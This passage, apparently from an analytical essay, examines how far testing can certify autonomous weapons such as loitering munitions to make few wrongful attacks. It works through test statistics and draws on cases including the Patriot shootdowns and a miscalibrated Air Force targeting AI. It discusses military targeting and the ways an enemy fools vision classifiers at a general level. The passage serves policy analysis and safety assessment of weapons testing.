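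A defender of certification can therefore abandon the billion-hour target and claim an error rate of 1 or 0.1 per cent, which testers can hope to demonstrate. But this weakens the comparison with airliners considerably. The public trusts aircraft software partly because it fails so rarely, and a weapon shown to err 0.1 per cent of the time warrants much less trust.

### When real targets are scarce

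The share of attacks that are wrong depends on how common targets are, as well as on the error rates measured on the test range. Suppose a group of munitions examines 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them targets. The munitions recognise 95 per cent of targets and mistake 1 per cent of the other vehicles for targets. They will attack about 19 targets and about 10 other vehicles, so roughly a third of their attacks will be wrong.

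The share changes sharply with the number of targets present, even if the munitions' ability to recognise vehicles stays the same:

| Targets among 1,000 vehicles | Targets attacked | Other vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong | Vehicles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 8 | 4 per cent | 98.2 per cent |
| 20 | 19 | 9.8 | 34 per cent | 98.9 per cent |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10 | 84 per cent | 99.0 per cent |

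With only two targets present, about 84 per cent of the attacks hit the wrong vehicle. The overall accuracy in the last column is misleading on its own, because it rises slightly even as a larger share of attacks hit the wrong vehicle. It rises because nearly all the vehicles are now non-targets, and the munitions classify about 99 per cent of those correctly.

This effect tends not to show up on test ranges, because testers put out plenty of the targets the munition is meant to attack. If half the vehicles on the range are targets, only about 1 per cent of the munition's attacks there will be wrong.

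The stricter criterion of one error in 1,000 would reduce wrong attacks, but about a third would still be wrong if two of every 1,000 vehicles were targets. To keep wrong attacks to 5 per cent with that mix, the munition could mistake only about one non-target in 10,000 for a target, and testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error to demonstrate that rate.

The share of targets can also change after the last reconnaissance. If scouts count 20 tanks among 1,000 vehicles and 18 of the tanks drive away before the munitions arrive, the expected share of wrong attacks rises from 34 to 84 per cent without any change in the munitions or their certificate.

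### Showing that a weapon beats people

Cummings would certify a weapon for moving targets only if it were significantly better than people in similar circumstances. Testing that means comparing two error rates, the weapon's and people's, which takes more trials than many people expect.

Suppose that soldiers wrongly attack 5 per cent of the vehicles they should spare and the munition wrongly attacks 3 per cent. Testers usually want no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference if there is none (the significance level), and at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). The standard formula combines a value from the normal distribution for each of these demands, 1.96 and 0.84, with the variability of the two error rates:

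*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500

Testers need about 1,500 vehicles for the munition and another 1,500 for the soldiers. If the rates were 3 and 4 per cent, they would need about 5,300 for each. Rarer errors would require even more vehicles, about 15,600 for each if the rates were 0.3 and 0.5 per cent, which might be realistic for attacks on clearly marked ambulances.

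Testers could show the soldiers and the munition the same vehicles, which makes the comparison fairer. This reduces the number of trials needed only if both tend to make mistakes about the same vehicles. The example of the overturned school bus suggests they might not, in which case testers would save few or no trials.

The human half of the experiment may be harder to run. Testers can show a computer 1,500 scenes in minutes, but soldiers get bored, learn the exercise and know that nobody is shooting at them. An exercise may therefore overstate how well soldiers would perform in combat. Testers could try to reproduce fatigue and fear, but they would then have to show that they had reproduced the right amount.

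### Many conditions and few days

The calculations so far treat all trials as alike, but a munition may recognise trucks well at noon and badly at dusk. A single error rate averages over these conditions, so it can be low even if the munition performs badly in one of them.

Ten factors that each take one of two values, such as day or night, dust or clear air, snow or bare ground, moving or parked, under a net or in the open, produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. To support a 1 per cent limit on the failure rate in each combination separately, testers would need 300 trials without a failure in each, or 307,200 in all. Real conditions also vary by degree, so the true number of combinations is larger.

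With only 300 trials, testers must leave at least 724 of the combinations untried. If the munition failed every time in just one combination, and all the combinations were equally common, 300 trials chosen at random would miss the flaw about 75 per cent of the time. The testers could then correctly claim that the average error rate is below 1 per cent, since it is actually about 0.1 per cent, but a commander who used the munition in that one combination would still see it fail every time.

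The assumption that trials are independent is as serious a problem as the number of conditions. In the earlier example of munitions with a shared flaw, dust haze on one day in 50 made every munition err, for an average error rate of 2 per cent. If testers fly 100 trials a day for ten days, they have an 82 per cent chance of encountering no haze and recording 1,000 trials without an error. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the error rate, less than a sixth of the true rate.

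For this flaw, they have only ten independent trials, one for each day, so they are wrong to count 1,000. They would have to test on 149 separate days to have a 95 per cent chance of testing in the haze at least once. Flying more munitions on the same days would not help. For the same reason, they would learn much less from 3,000 passes over the same 30 trucks than from single passes over 3,000 different trucks.

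Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that when an assessor doubts that trials are independent, the first failure-free trials raise the assessor's worst-case confidence, but as the failure-free record grows, that confidence eventually falls towards zero. This happens because the assessor has not ruled out that a very long run of successes could have come from a long spell of easy conditions.

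### Getting by with fewer live trials

Engineers have several ways to reduce the number of live trials needed. Each replaces some trials with an assumption, so an official who relies on one needs to know what the assumption is and how it has been checked.

In simulation, testers can fly the munition over millions of artificial vehicles and vary the weather, camouflage and traffic each time. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), considers simulation necessary because live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". But DOT&E also insists, in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), that testers keep comparing the simulator's predictions with the results of physical tests.

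Those comparisons limit what the simulation can establish. Suppose the munition makes no errors in 300,000 simulated encounters, which supports a limit of 0.001 per cent on its error rate inside the simulator. Testers then repeat 59 of those encounters, chosen at random, with real vehicles, and the simulator predicts every result correctly. By the rule of three, the simulator could still be wrong in up to about 5 per cent of encounters, and the real munition could attack the wrong vehicle in all of those. These results alone therefore support a limit of about 5 per cent on the real error rate, much the same as the 59 real tests would support without the simulation.

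Testers can do better if they understand why the simulator is accurate. Physicists can model a falling bomb with great confidence because they know the laws that govern its fall, but nobody has comparable laws for how a neural network will respond to a muddy truck. Simulations have been wrong even about well-understood equipment. DOT&E (2015) reported that they had failed to reproduce the results of many live tests in which an unmanned ship defended itself against cruise missiles. Simulation is still an excellent way to find errors, since each failure gives engineers something specific to look for in the field.

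In importance sampling, testers run extra trials in the conditions where they expect failures, then correct for the over-representation. Suppose haze affects 1 per cent of encounters, and the munition errs on 10 per cent of vehicles in haze. A thousand ordinary trials would include about ten in haze and perhaps one error, too few to estimate the error rate well. If testers instead run 500 of the trials in haze, they should see about 50 errors. Haze is now 50 times as common as in real use, so they count each error as one-fiftieth of an error. That gives one haze error per 1,000 encounters, or 0.1 per cent. They would need about 55,000 ordinary trials to estimate this figure as precisely.

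Importance sampling depends on knowing which conditions cause errors and how common those conditions will be. If haze affects 5 per cent of encounters instead of 1 per cent, its contribution to the error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The method also gives testers much more information about the dangers they suspect but slightly less about the rest. Even if all 500 trials in clear air are free of errors, they support an upper limit of only 0.6 per cent on the error rate there.

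**Prior evidence.** A Bayesian assessor starts with a degree of belief based on earlier evidence and revises it as results arrive. Suppose an official judges that an earlier model's record and the developer's laboratory tests are together equivalent to 2,700 trials without a failure. Another 300 live trials without a failure would bring the total to 3,000, enough to put an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. Nine-tenths of the support for that limit would come from the official's judgment of the earlier evidence.

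Littlewood and Strigini found that this is typical of demanding claims. An assessor who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test started. They also doubt that a developer's good record can justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all eight projects that used it, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it will succeed on the ninth is only (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 per cent. They add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so it is hard to decide how much of an old munition's record should count towards a new one.

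Salako and Muhammad use a more cautious version, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs the evidence can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that the system meets its target. The method then calculates the lowest final confidence that any starting beliefs consistent with those statements could produce. Salako and Muhammad applied this method to a safety monitor in a driverless car, which can fail either by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should.

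In one example, an assessor reaches 95 per cent confidence in a monitor after a long clean record, then sees one failure. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never make that kind of mistake, the failure may show that this monitor is not good. Worst-case confidence then drops to zero, and no number of further successes can restore it. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of mistake, confidence can recover, but in one case that took about ten trillion further successes. An analysis that ignored the difference between the two kinds of mistake would have required about a thousandth as many.

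Those totals are so large because the example allows only about one failure in ten billion decisions. A weapon's reliability target would be much looser, but test reports that list "failures" without separating missed targets from wrongful attacks can still make an assessor too confident, even one who is trying to be careful.

In a designed experiment, testers can learn which factors matter without trying every combination of conditions. With ten factors that each take two values, they can measure the effect of each factor and each pair of factors by testing 128 well-chosen combinations out of 1,024. DOT&E promotes such designs as a way to get the most information from scarce test resources.

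Using fewer trials assumes that three or more factors rarely combine to produce an effect that none of the pairs would reveal. A net, low sun and dust might be harmless singly and in pairs, yet together make a truck look like a tank. The 128 trials are also too few to reveal much about rare errors, because a munition that errs 1 per cent of the time would probably make only one or two mistakes in all of them. Testers can learn more from the design if they record a measure that varies from trial to trial, such as the classifier's confidence score, and see which conditions push it in the wrong direction. They can then concentrate other trials on those conditions.

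The remedies work best together. A designed experiment can identify haze as a problem, importance sampling can measure how bad it is, and live tests can check a simulator in haze. Littlewood and Strigini expected such combinations to improve confidence, but not dramatically, and that still seems right for conditions nobody has thought to include.

### How many live tests weapons get

The StormBreaker, or Small Diameter Bomb II, is a useful comparison because it does part of the munition's job. It is a 250-pound American glide bomb that can strike moving vehicles in bad weather. People choose the target and can send the bomb updates in flight. In its main mode, though, its radar and infrared seeker has to find the vehicle and can classify it as wheeled or tracked.

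According to DOT&E's *SDB II*, in its 2018 fiscal year report, the US Air Force had used 101 of the bombs in all its testing by then. In one group of 22 flights, the bomb successfully engaged and correctly classified its target 19 times. Three failures in 22 are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 32 per cent. Early operational tests produced 17 successes in 20 attempts, which DOT&E called an acceptable estimate but not enough to say with confidence that the bomb would meet its final reliability requirement. The report also describes a 2014 failure that engineers thought they had fixed until a similar one apparently occurred in a later test.

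The first phase of operational testing ended in 2019 after 59 releases. DOT&E's *SDB II* entry for that year lists 45 successes, nine failures and five releases excluded because of problems with the test itself. Three of the failures involved the seeker or its algorithms, and the rest had causes such as faulty cryptographic software and damage to the seeker's dome. Even if the bomb had succeeded in all 59 releases, the record would have supported only a claim that it fails no more than 5 per cent of the time.

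Other missiles have had fewer tests. The LRASM, an American anti-ship missile, locates ships with its own sensors, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon's weapons tester has an update on the Navy's new long-range* (2021). DOT&E recorded six free-flight tests of it in fiscal year 2018, two of which used a pair of missiles. An upgraded version flew two such tests in 2022, and DOT&E lists one test event in 2023 and one in 2024. FlightGlobal reported that the AARGM-ER, which homes in on radars, succeeded in one of its three tests in fiscal year 2025. In one run of 16 shots, the JASSM, an older cruise missile, succeeded 15 times, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Official*.

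The last column of the table gives the highest failure rate compatible with each record, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming the tests were independent.

| Weapon and tests | Counted trials | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StormBreaker, first operational phase | 54 | 9 | 27 per cent |
| JASSM, one test series | 16 | 1 | 26 per cent |
| LRASM, 2018 fiscal year | 8 missiles | Assumed to be 0 | 31 per cent |
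| AARGM-ER, 2025 fiscal year | 3 | 2 | 98 per cent |

The weapons may still be good despite these limits. Most of the tests checked whether a missile flew, guided itself and hit what somebody had sent it to hit, and a missile that fails may fall harmlessly short. The armed forces also had other evidence, including simulations and tests of individual parts. But supporting a claim that an autonomous weapon wrongly attacks fewer than one vehicle in 1,000 would take thousands of encounters with vehicles it should spare, and none of these programmes fired nearly that many weapons.

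A developer of cheap loitering munitions could reply that testers should count decisions to attack rather than firings. They can fly an unarmed munition over traffic, record each decision, and land it to use again. The StormBreaker programme did something similar by carrying the seeker past targets on aircraft. DOT&E reported more than 2,260 runs and 483 hours of operation without a seeker failure, which shows that the seeker kept working but not that it classified every target correctly.

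This is the defender's best answer to the shortage of live tests, and it makes 3,000 trials feasible for recognising vehicles. The runs still need to cover varied conditions. The StormBreaker's 2,260 runs came from 20 rounds of flights, which covered a wide range of terrain and weather but probably far fewer than 2,260 independent sets of conditions. The simulation that used the data also had gaps. It included an older type of small boat but no modern ones, which DOT&E asked the Air Force to add.

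## Why results from the test range may not hold in battle

Test results predict how a weapon will behave in battle only if the battle resembles the test. Suppose the loitering munition completes 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack, enough to put an upper limit of about 0.1 per cent on its error rate. If a tenth of the vehicles it later encounters are in conditions that the testers never tried, the trials provide no evidence about that tenth, and the error rate there could be as high as 100 per cent. If *u* is the share of encounters in untried conditions, the highest error rate that the trials leave possible is:

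(1 − *u*) × 0.1 per cent + *u* × 100 per cent

If one encounter in ten falls outside the tested conditions (*u* = 0.1), the limit is about 10 per cent, a hundred times the figure the trials seemed to support. Even if only one encounter in 100 does, the limit is 1.1 per cent. Another 30,000 trials in the tested conditions would reduce the 10.1 per cent limit only to 10.0 per cent. The munition will probably do much better in new conditions, but an official who assumes so is relying on engineering judgment, not on the trials.

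Battle can differ from the test in four ways. A weapon may meet a natural condition so rare that nobody tested for it. Its targets and surroundings may look different from the images its designers used. The enemy may change tactics to defeat it. Or the weapon may work well alone but go wrong when other systems operate nearby.

### Conditions nobody tried

Testers have limited time, so they try the conditions they expect. Software can fail on a single unexpected value, such as a date or a position on the map, while working on all the others. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, describes six American F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in February 2007 as they reached the international date line. The aircraft lost navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications. Apparently the software could not handle the change of date. The pilots got home and engineers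 soon fixed the fault, but flights that stayed on one side of the line would never have revealed it.

In a much worse case, the untested condition was how long the system had been running. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud ballistic missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the software kept time.

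Engineers designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. They expected crews to move it often and to run it for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia, the Army used batteries in fixed positions against Scuds that flew at about 3,750 mph, and some crews left them running for days.

When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of detection to calculate where it should appear next. The computer then processed only what the radar detected within that area, called the range gate. The system's clock kept a whole-number count of tenths of a second, which the computer converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second with each tick. The error grew for as long as the system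 stayed on.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.165 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.343 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the gate had moved so far that the radar searched for the Scud in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

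Two weeks earlier, Israeli crews, who recorded their systems' performance, had warned the Army that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials knew that the Patriot would lose a Scud at a shift of 50 per cent. Because the error grew steadily, the limit worked out at 20 hours, but GAO found that officials never used the Israeli data to calculate it. They assumed that other crews did not run their systems for as long as eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared that the equipment might shut the system down.

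Engineers released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later the project office warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A tester could have found the fault by leaving a Patriot running for a day and then simulating a Scud attack, and the Army did run an endurance test after the war. Nobody had a reason to run one earlier because everyone believed that crews would move every few hours. The loitering munition flies for only an hour, so this error would not affect it. But its designers will have made other assumptions about how troops will use it, such as how long they will store it or how recently they will have updated its map.

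### Targets that look different

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. It particularly affects learned software because a neural network learns whichever features best separate its training images, and some of these may depend on the camera, season or background rather than the object. If nearly every training picture of a tank shows it from the side, on sand, the network may recognise tanks well on a desert range but poorly from above in a muddy field.

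If battle differs from testing only in how often each condition occurs, as when haze is more common than expected, testers can recalculate the overall error rate from the rates they measured in each condition. They cannot do this for a new sensor or an unfamiliar type of vehicle, because they have not measured an error rate for it.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program worked well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and its accuracy on that data was only about 25 per cent.

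According to the original account, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), the 90 per cent was the program's confidence in its own answers, not an accuracy that anyone had measured or promised. People often retell the story as if the program should have been 90 per cent accurate. The 25 per cent score that Simpson described came from a test, although Military Times later wrote that it came from real conditions. That score is a poor guide to what a current classifier would achieve, because the account does not give the number of test images and vision software has improved a great deal since.

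The mismatch between the Air Force program's confidence and its accuracy matters more than the 25 per cent accuracy itself. The loitering munition attacks when its classifier is at least 90 per cent confident, a threshold its designers chose because they expect about nine in ten such answers to be right. If the Air Force program's confidence was typical of its individual answers, about three-quarters of those above the threshold would have been wrong. A confidence score calibrated on one kind of image may be unreliable on another, and the threshold would not alert the commander that anything had changed.

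Simpson blamed the training data, which is harder for armed forces to correct than for makers of driverless cars. The car makers can photograph more pedestrians and streetlights whenever they need to, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are scarce and mostly come from a few angles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic images generated from real ones. These can supply missing angles and weather, but if nobody knows what a vehicle looks like after its crew has welded a cage over it, the synthetic version will be a guess.

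Newer software still has this problem. In Cummings's 2025 paper, a drone's vision system made the same kind of confident mistake when it identified a truck as a tank.

### An enemy who searches for weaknesses

Unlike natural conditions, an enemy can adapt to a weapon after it has passed its tests. Suppose, as before, that the munition fails in one of 1,024 combinations of conditions, so that its average error rate is about 0.1 per cent. An enemy who discovers that combination can try to recreate it around every tank. The average error rate then no longer applies, because the enemy is choosing the conditions the munition meets.

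Excalibur, an American artillery shell, is a recent example. It steers by satellite signals to coordinates that people have entered, so it does not choose its own targets. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a congressional hearing in 2024 that the shell hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. The shell had not changed, but its earlier test results applied only to a battlefield without that jamming.

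Retesting may not keep up with changes this fast. In the earlier example, testers needed 149 separate days to be reasonably sure of finding a fault that appeared only in dust haze. An enemy who adapts within six weeks could change tactics three times in that time.

An enemy can also exploit a munition that recognises targets by their appearance. Cummings notes that researchers have altered street signs and faces so that vision systems misidentified them, and soldiers have long used camouflage and decoys. An enemy may want the munition to miss a tank or to strike something of no military value. The second aim is more dangerous for bystanders, because the object struck may be a civilian's tractor. The enemy doesn't need to understand the software to do either. A unit that sees which of its vehicles survive can copy what their crews did.

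Testers sometimes leave out even the enemy tricks they know about. The United States' main defence against long-range missiles had to distinguish warheads from debris and decoys, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, complained in about 2012 that none of the system's recent flight tests had checked this realistically. Two of those tests failed despite this simplification.

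### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming is also a reason to put more autonomy into weapons. Pilots fly small attack drones by radio, and Russian jamming often cuts the link just before impact. Engineers therefore add software that follows the target once the pilot has marked it on the screen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

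That is a large improvement under real combat conditions, and it is evidence that AI can work on a battlefield. But, as with the Tomahawk, a person has already chosen the target. The figure does not measure how often the same software would choose the wrong vehicle if nobody had marked one, and there is much less public evidence on that question.

Every Ukrainian manufacturer that spoke to Military Times for a 2026 article said it left the final decision to strike to an operator. One company's representative said this was to protect civilians. Companies have an interest in sounding reassuring, and they may do something different when the link to the operator fails. Still, these firms know more than almost anyone about how AI-guided drones perform in combat, and they say they do not rely on the drones to choose targets unsupervised.

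### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

The Patriot no longer had its clock problem by the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and it did well there at its main job, stopping ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

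In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its transponder, which should have answered coded radio questions to identify the aircraft as friendly, had a fault that the crew did not know about. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

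The Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as flying straight at the battery. The crew sent a coded identification request, received no reply and fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men aboard.

The British inquiry found eight contributory factors, one of which was the classification rule. Its designers had based it on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so it covered a very wide range of flight paths, including that of a Tornado coming in to land. The inquiry concluded that the rule should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Patriot had a broad target profile, and commanders were using it in airspace full of friendly aircraft that could match that profile.

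The crew also lacked information. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let the Patriot stay in automatic mode but kept it from firing. In early April, a Patriot's computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an F/A-18 was shot down. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied both shootdowns for the Army, explains how this happened in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

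The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Near its target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot was killed.

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024) adds in *Machine Failing* that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce tracks of missiles that were not there. A test with one battery would not show this effect, however often testers repeated it. The official investigation put more weight on the operators. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it found that people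 at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile.

The standby rule had been a sensible response to the first accident, but combined with automatic mode, it meant that an order to prepare the launchers caused them to fire. Someone assessing the launchers, the software and the headquarters procedure separately might have approved all three.

### What the earlier tests had shown

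Tests and training exercises had given some warning of the shootdowns. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had found that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Engineers did not fully correct the problem, and instructors did not teach crews about it. Officials assumed that operators would catch the mistakes but never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board also found that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

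Part of the gap between test and battle came from how people used the results. The Patriot's tests had correctly shown a problem, but the Army fielded the system on an untested belief about its crews. Boeing made much the same mistake with 737 MAX pilots. The Patriot's history supports the recommendation by Americans for Responsible Innovation that the military examine design weaknesses before it awards a contract.

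British investigators found that the Army trained the crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this training focused more on general threats than on false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

Friendly aircraft also outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of fighting, or more than 4,000 for each missile that the Patriots engaged. The Patriots shot down two of these aircraft, a rate of about one per 20,000 sorties. To show beforehand that the rate was no higher than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 sorties without a shootdown, more than the coalition flew in the war. Yet by Hawley's count the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements,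 because there were so few enemy missiles to engage.

Newer autonomous systems also fail when they interact with other systems. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, an autonomous boat stalled and a second one, from a different manufacturer, hit it and ran over its deck. Reuters reported that the causes included human error and a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The loitering munition could have similar problems if it shares the square with another maker's munitions, or if friendly vehicles carry transponders that can fail as the Tornado's did.

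American trials of AI that only advises people have had problems too. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that AI tools in a 2025 Air Force exercise produced battle plans quickly, but some of them would not have worked. The staff could reject a bad plan before anyone acted on it, but nobody could reject a bad decision by the munition once it was out of contact.

### Bringing the range closer to the battle

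Better testing can close much of this gap. After the shootdowns, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, urged the Army to test the Patriot during exercises with allied forces that included many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons. Such exercises can reveal missing codes, misunderstood orders and interference between radars, none of which appears when one battery fires at one target.

An exercise is even more useful if the opposing force is free to use tactics the testers haven't planned for. Testers usually know how a weapon works and tend to try it in the situations it was designed for, whereas opponents who want to win will look for situations it can't handle. DOT&E also asked for specialists to attack the Patriot's computers during exercises. In the munition's exercises, the opposing team could change its nets and decoys after each flight, so that testers could measure how quickly performance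 fell as well as how good it was on the first day. But the team will have only a few weeks and its own ideas, and it will have to follow peacetime rules. A real enemy has more people and a stronger motive, and will keep adapting after the exercise ends.

Test results also depend on how well troops are trained. Hawley found that soldiers often arrive at operational tests poorly trained on the new equipment, which makes it hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the weapon or the crew. He also criticises the Army for treating soldiers' performance in tests as a support issue, separate from the system's performance. Patriot testers could therefore pass the hardware without learning whether anyone could catch its mistakes.

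The Army can't fly thousands of aircraft over a test range, so it relies on simulators that feed artificial radar signals to real Patriot equipment. DOT&E considers them necessary for testing a battalion against realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. In 2010 the Army linked two of these simulators for the first time in an operational test, so that headquarters could see a combined picture from two batteries. DOT&E reported that the software upgrade in that test improved performance against some types of threat and worsened it against others, so results from old software may not apply to new versions.

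These simulators also need checking against physical tests. DOT&E asked the Army to check its models by flying a test against an anti-radiation missile, since the Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for this kind of weapon. The Army put the test off until 2021, 18 years after the shootdown, because, according to DOT&E, it had no suitable target. Without such a test, the simulators' predictions about these missiles rested largely on the simulator designers' understanding of them.

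The same limit applies to any simulation of a future enemy. Its designers can include only the camouflage and jamming they have seen or can imagine. Testers could have included a Patriot running for 100 hours, since the calculation was simple, but only if someone had asked how long crews would leave it on. Testers add many conditions to their lists only after an accident. Wood accepts that testing is never really complete, especially for weapons, since enemies keep looking for ways to undermine them. He concludes that developers should treat test failures as valuable information, and warns that punishing failures encourages developers to hide problems.

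The default suggested earlier for the munition, to hold fire at anything unfamiliar, might not have saved the Tornado over Kuwait, because the aircraft's flight path matched the Patriot's rule for identifying an enemy missile.

### When surprise defeats people

People also make mistakes when surprised, often in the same situations. In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. The suspected shooter was a Kuwaiti F/A-18, which has a human pilot, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. All six Americans survived. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots later said on state television that their raid had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious reason to claim credit.

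If the suspicion is right, a person may have repeated one mistake three times within minutes, much as copies of a program would. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* also describes how the crew of an American warship shot down one of their own navy's jets over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile. It is hard to argue from these cases that a person at the controls reliably prevents such mistakes.

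A fairer comparison would include cases where people fail to recover from surprise as well as cases where they succeed. Some of the best evidence comes from the Patriot, because its crews worked with a machine that was usually right. Like Heller, Hawley finds that people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who have not been controlling a system are slower to notice that something is wrong and take longer to correct it. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

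Training can make people as inflexible as software. Army investigators criticised the Patriot crews' training for emphasising rote drills over judgment. Crews who had mastered the drills believed they were ready for combat, but they were prepared only for combat that followed the drills. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that operators still made similar mistakes in tests, particularly when events departed from the script and they met something they had not practised.

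*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces people's failure to correct machines to the users, the design of the system and the organisation around it. Telling an operator to be more careful addresses only the first of these causes.

People do better when they have time. The British inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had about a minute according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley. Either way, they had no second source of information and believed a missile was heading for them.

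People also handle unexpected software failures better when they can talk to others who know something different. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with planning software that began to fail when demand exceeded what its designers had allowed for. Ding recounts that its engineers, who belonged to an Air Force unit that worked closely with the users, devised several fixes and tried them on a separate copy within 12 hours. The operation eventually flew out more than 120,000 people. At Dhahran, engineers also understood the fault and had written a correction, but they did not know how the crews were using the system, and the crews did not know how long they could safely run it.

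The evidence therefore favours people who have some time, an independent source of information, practice with unfamiliar problems and an active part in the work. Air traffic controllers and submarine crews often have these advantages, and Hawley cites them as examples of organisations that handle the unexpected well. He does not think Patriot units met that standard.

He also accepts that some attacks leave no time for a person to correct a mistake. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on deciding each shot may be overwhelmed, so a highly automated defence is the better choice. But a munition that spends an hour searching a 10 km square for tanks usually leaves time for a person to look again at a doubtful vehicle, as long as the radio link works and someone is watching.

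## Limiting the weapon to the conditions in which it was tested

Several of the failures described above began when a weapon encountered something its testers had not tried. A defender of certification can respond by restricting the weapon to its operating envelope, the conditions for which people have tested and approved it. The certificate would cover only those conditions, and a commander would check before launch that the day's conditions fell within them. In flight, a runtime monitor would check whether the munition had crossed a limit. If it had, the munition would abort or refer the decision to its operator.

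In the earlier calculation, where one encounter in ten fell outside the tested conditions, an envelope that worked perfectly would cut the highest possible error rate from about 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

### Target, area, time and civilians

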